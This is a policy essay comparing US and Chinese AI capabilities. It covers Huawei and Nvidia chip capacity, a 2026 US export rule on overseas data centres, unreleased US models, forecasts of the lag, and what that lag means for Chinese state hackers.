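The best argument that the US lead will last is about chips. Developers need large numbers of them to run experiments, train models and serve customers. The US company Nvidia makes most of the chips that leading developers use, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival.

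In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling units to calculate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled them. They concluded that three buildings were operating, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for such comparisons. They put the true figure between 36,000 and 141,000.

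Horinger had roughly 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. By 27 November, two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put the US site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, and Horinger's capacity was 5.5% of that. According to Epoch AI, Google had a site of Horinger's present size in August 2024, so China's largest sites are more than two years behind on this measure. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the largest site's capacity keeps doubling at the same rate, Horinger will then have about 2% of it.

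Comparing single sites can mislead, since a country can spread its chips over many places. But Cottier and Bye searched China's main data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. National output looks similarly uneven. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the computing power of each and find that Huawei's total is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's.

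Huawei's biggest shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to a chip fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories make more. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei hopes to narrow the gap per chip with a new design called LogicFolding, but the design will not reach its AI chips until 2030.

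In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China already exceeds what it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

China's largest data centres are more than two years behind, which seems to imply a much larger lag in models than the lag of months that researchers have measured. Chinese developers may use their chips better, and training on US models' answers saves them some computing. They have also had more chips than a survey of Chinese data centres would show, because they rented Nvidia chips in other countries.

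### The rule on overseas data centres

A US rule meant to end this took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced US chips to a data centre abroad now needs an export licence if the data centre offers Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the limit as about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. That is less than 1% of Horinger's capacity.

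The rule could matter a great deal to Moonshot, because Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in the development of Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited by KIberblick. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said better safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay, and the chip rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

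All of this comes from unnamed insiders, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to stress the damage. Some outside signs suggest that the rule has had an effect. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres were approaching US clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November. But the rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, and Chinese developers have found ways around earlier restrictions.

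Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if every new model came as close to the leading US models as Kimi K3 did. Suppose a developer is four months behind on release day and releases a major model every six months. Its lag grows to ten months just before the next release and averages seven. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to 16 months and average ten. Smaller updates reduce this effect, as when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months after K3. Other Chinese developers may also release something better in the meantime.

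The rule also weakens the standard objection to arguments about chips, which is that the lag has shrunk even though the United States has restricted exports since 2022. Chinese developers narrowed the lag partly with US chips that they could still use despite the earlier restrictions. If Kimi K3 depended on such chips, its success is weak evidence of what Moonshot could do without them.

### The models that US companies hold back

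Public comparisons also leave out the strongest US models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that some staff wanted to keep future models internal or stop training new ones.

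Anonymous employees who want their companies to slow down could exaggerate, but some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

Chinese developers have unreleased models too. The lag in what each country can build is therefore

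public lag + US delay before release − Chinese delay before release.

If the public lag is five months, and US companies hold back their models for four months and Chinese companies for one, the real lag is eight months. (These delays are invented, because no company publishes them.) If US companies stopped releasing their best models, China would soon appear to catch up in every public test, regardless of the real lag. Chinese developers would also be unable to distil those models, because they would have no access to them.

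A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. METR examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. If US developers kept such a speed-up to themselves and China progressed half as fast, China would fall six months further behind every year.

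Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Chinese companies also use AI in their research, either their own models or US models they access through intermediaries. The lead compounds only if the unreleased models are much better at research than the tools everyone else has, and neither company has published a comparison.

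### Reasons to expect China to catch up

Huawei's chips have become much more useful to Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, once reported that DeepSeek served most of its users on Western hardware and that trying to use Huawei chips had delayed its next model. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for V4.1-Flash.

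Answering users' requests is easier than training a new model, because a request needs only a few chips for a short time, while training needs thousands working together for weeks. But every request that DeepSeek moves to Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs as well. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* says this claim still needs technical scrutiny. The number of chips is at least believable, since Horinger alone has twice as many.

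Software remains an obstacle to using Chinese chips. Epoch AI says the programs developers need are bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to accept the higher costs of using Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones.

Developers can also get better models out of the chips they have. Z.ai built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, but the only evidence for this is the company's own comparison. A better-documented example is DeepSeek's August 2026 update of V4 Pro, which scored six points higher on Epoch AI's index than the April version. DeepSeek made that gain in less than four months, while US developers would take five at their average rate. Greater efficiency does not automatically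 favour China, because a US company that adopts the same method can apply it to many more chips.

China also has several developers that can take the national lead, so trouble at one doesn't have to hold back the others. Between late January and mid-July 2026, the best Chinese score on Epoch AI's index rose six times. Moonshot set three of the records, Alibaba two and Z.ai one. The new chip rule is a bigger threat than a failure at one company because it affects all the developers at once. For example, The Business Times says The New York Times has reported that Alibaba too used Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre.

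DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models. On METR's trend, that would mean US models could handle tasks 1.8 to 3.2 times as long as V4 could. A company selling a model has no obvious reason to exaggerate its lag, so the estimate is useful evidence that a lag exists. It is a less reliable measure of the lag's size, since CAISI's figure was higher. It also doesn't predict how long the lag will last, because a developer could stay three to six months behind for a decade.

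### Comparing the forecasts

Forecasts about chips are gloomier for China than forecasts about models. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations calls it "virtually impossible" for Huawei to close the gap and expects China's chip shortage to get worse as demand grows. But it says that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The forecast therefore depends on US policy as much as on Chinese engineering. The think tank wants export controls to stay, and its argument supports that position.

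In January 2026, even technology leaders in China were playing down the prospect of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

| Forecast | What would bear it out | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The lag grows to as much as nine months (Ahmed) | A best Chinese score of about 159 on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2026 | A score of 165 or more |
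| Moonshot's major releases take a year or more without overseas chips (The Business Times) | No Kimi K4 before mid-2027 | Kimi K4 early in 2027, with overseas access cut off |
| Huawei does not catch Nvidia by 2030 (Somala and Bye) | Chinese developers still pay more or wait longer to train on Huawei chips | Several leading models trained entirely on Huawei chips, without delays |
| Open-weight models reach today's best closed ones in 2027 (Britain's National Cyber Security Centre) | An open-weight model breaks into UK AISI's Zero Energy range as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra | No such result by the end of 2027 |
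| China can never get ahead by distilling (US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent) | US models still lead every broad controlled comparison years from now | A distilled Chinese model leads one |

The scores in the first row come from Epoch AI's trend line, which projects that the best US model will score about 170 points at the end of 2026, with a likely range of 166 to 176. The line passed 159 nine months before that date and 165 four months before it. The best Chinese score by mid-August was Kimi K3's 157.3, so Chinese developers would need to make some progress to be only nine months behind at the end of the year.

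Most of these forecasts are compatible. Huawei could remain far behind Nvidia while Chinese models stay several months behind US ones, as they have since 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre's forecast could come true without China catching up, because a constant lag of four to eight months would bring open-weight models to today's US level in the spring or summer of 2027.

The evidence suggests that over the next year Chinese models will stay several months behind US models or fall further behind. The new rule restricts a source of chips that at least one leading Chinese model reportedly depended on, and there are too few domestic chips to replace them. The rule may take a while to affect published models, because developers had already trained some of the next ones before it took effect. Forecasts beyond 2027 depend on Chinese memory production, US export policy and whether AI speeds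 up research mainly for the companies that already lead. None of these forecasts justifies saying that China will always be behind.

### What each outcome would mean for state hackers

Chip restrictions mainly affect developers. A hacking unit that has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro needs very few chips to run it and can keep using it whatever happens to Moonshot's next model. What happens to that next model affects when hackers get something better.

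If the lag stays at about eight months, then in about eight months a Chinese model will be able to carry out any attack that only the best public US model can carry out today. If the lag doubles, hackers will have to wait about 16 months. A longer lag delays hackers who rely on Chinese models but does not stop them if the target's defences stay the same, because their model only needs to be good enough for the attack.

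Well-defended targets become harder to hack while Chinese models catch up. Suppose a new US model can find a certain kind of flaw, and defenders who use it need five months to find and repair such flaws in their own software. Hackers who get an equally good Chinese model after eight months will find the flaws already fixed, but if the lag shrinks to three months, they will have two months to attack. A few months' lag could therefore decide whether hackers get into these targets, and Chinese agencies would have a strong reason to want US models for as long as the lag exceeded the time defenders need.

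If US companies don't release their strongest models, hackers will have to choose between weaker public US models and Chinese models that are steadily catching up with them. More hackers would probably choose the Chinese models, so Anthropic and OpenAI would catch fewer Chinese state hackers. The companies' reports would then look much the same as if China had caught up, even while the US lead in unreleased models was growing.
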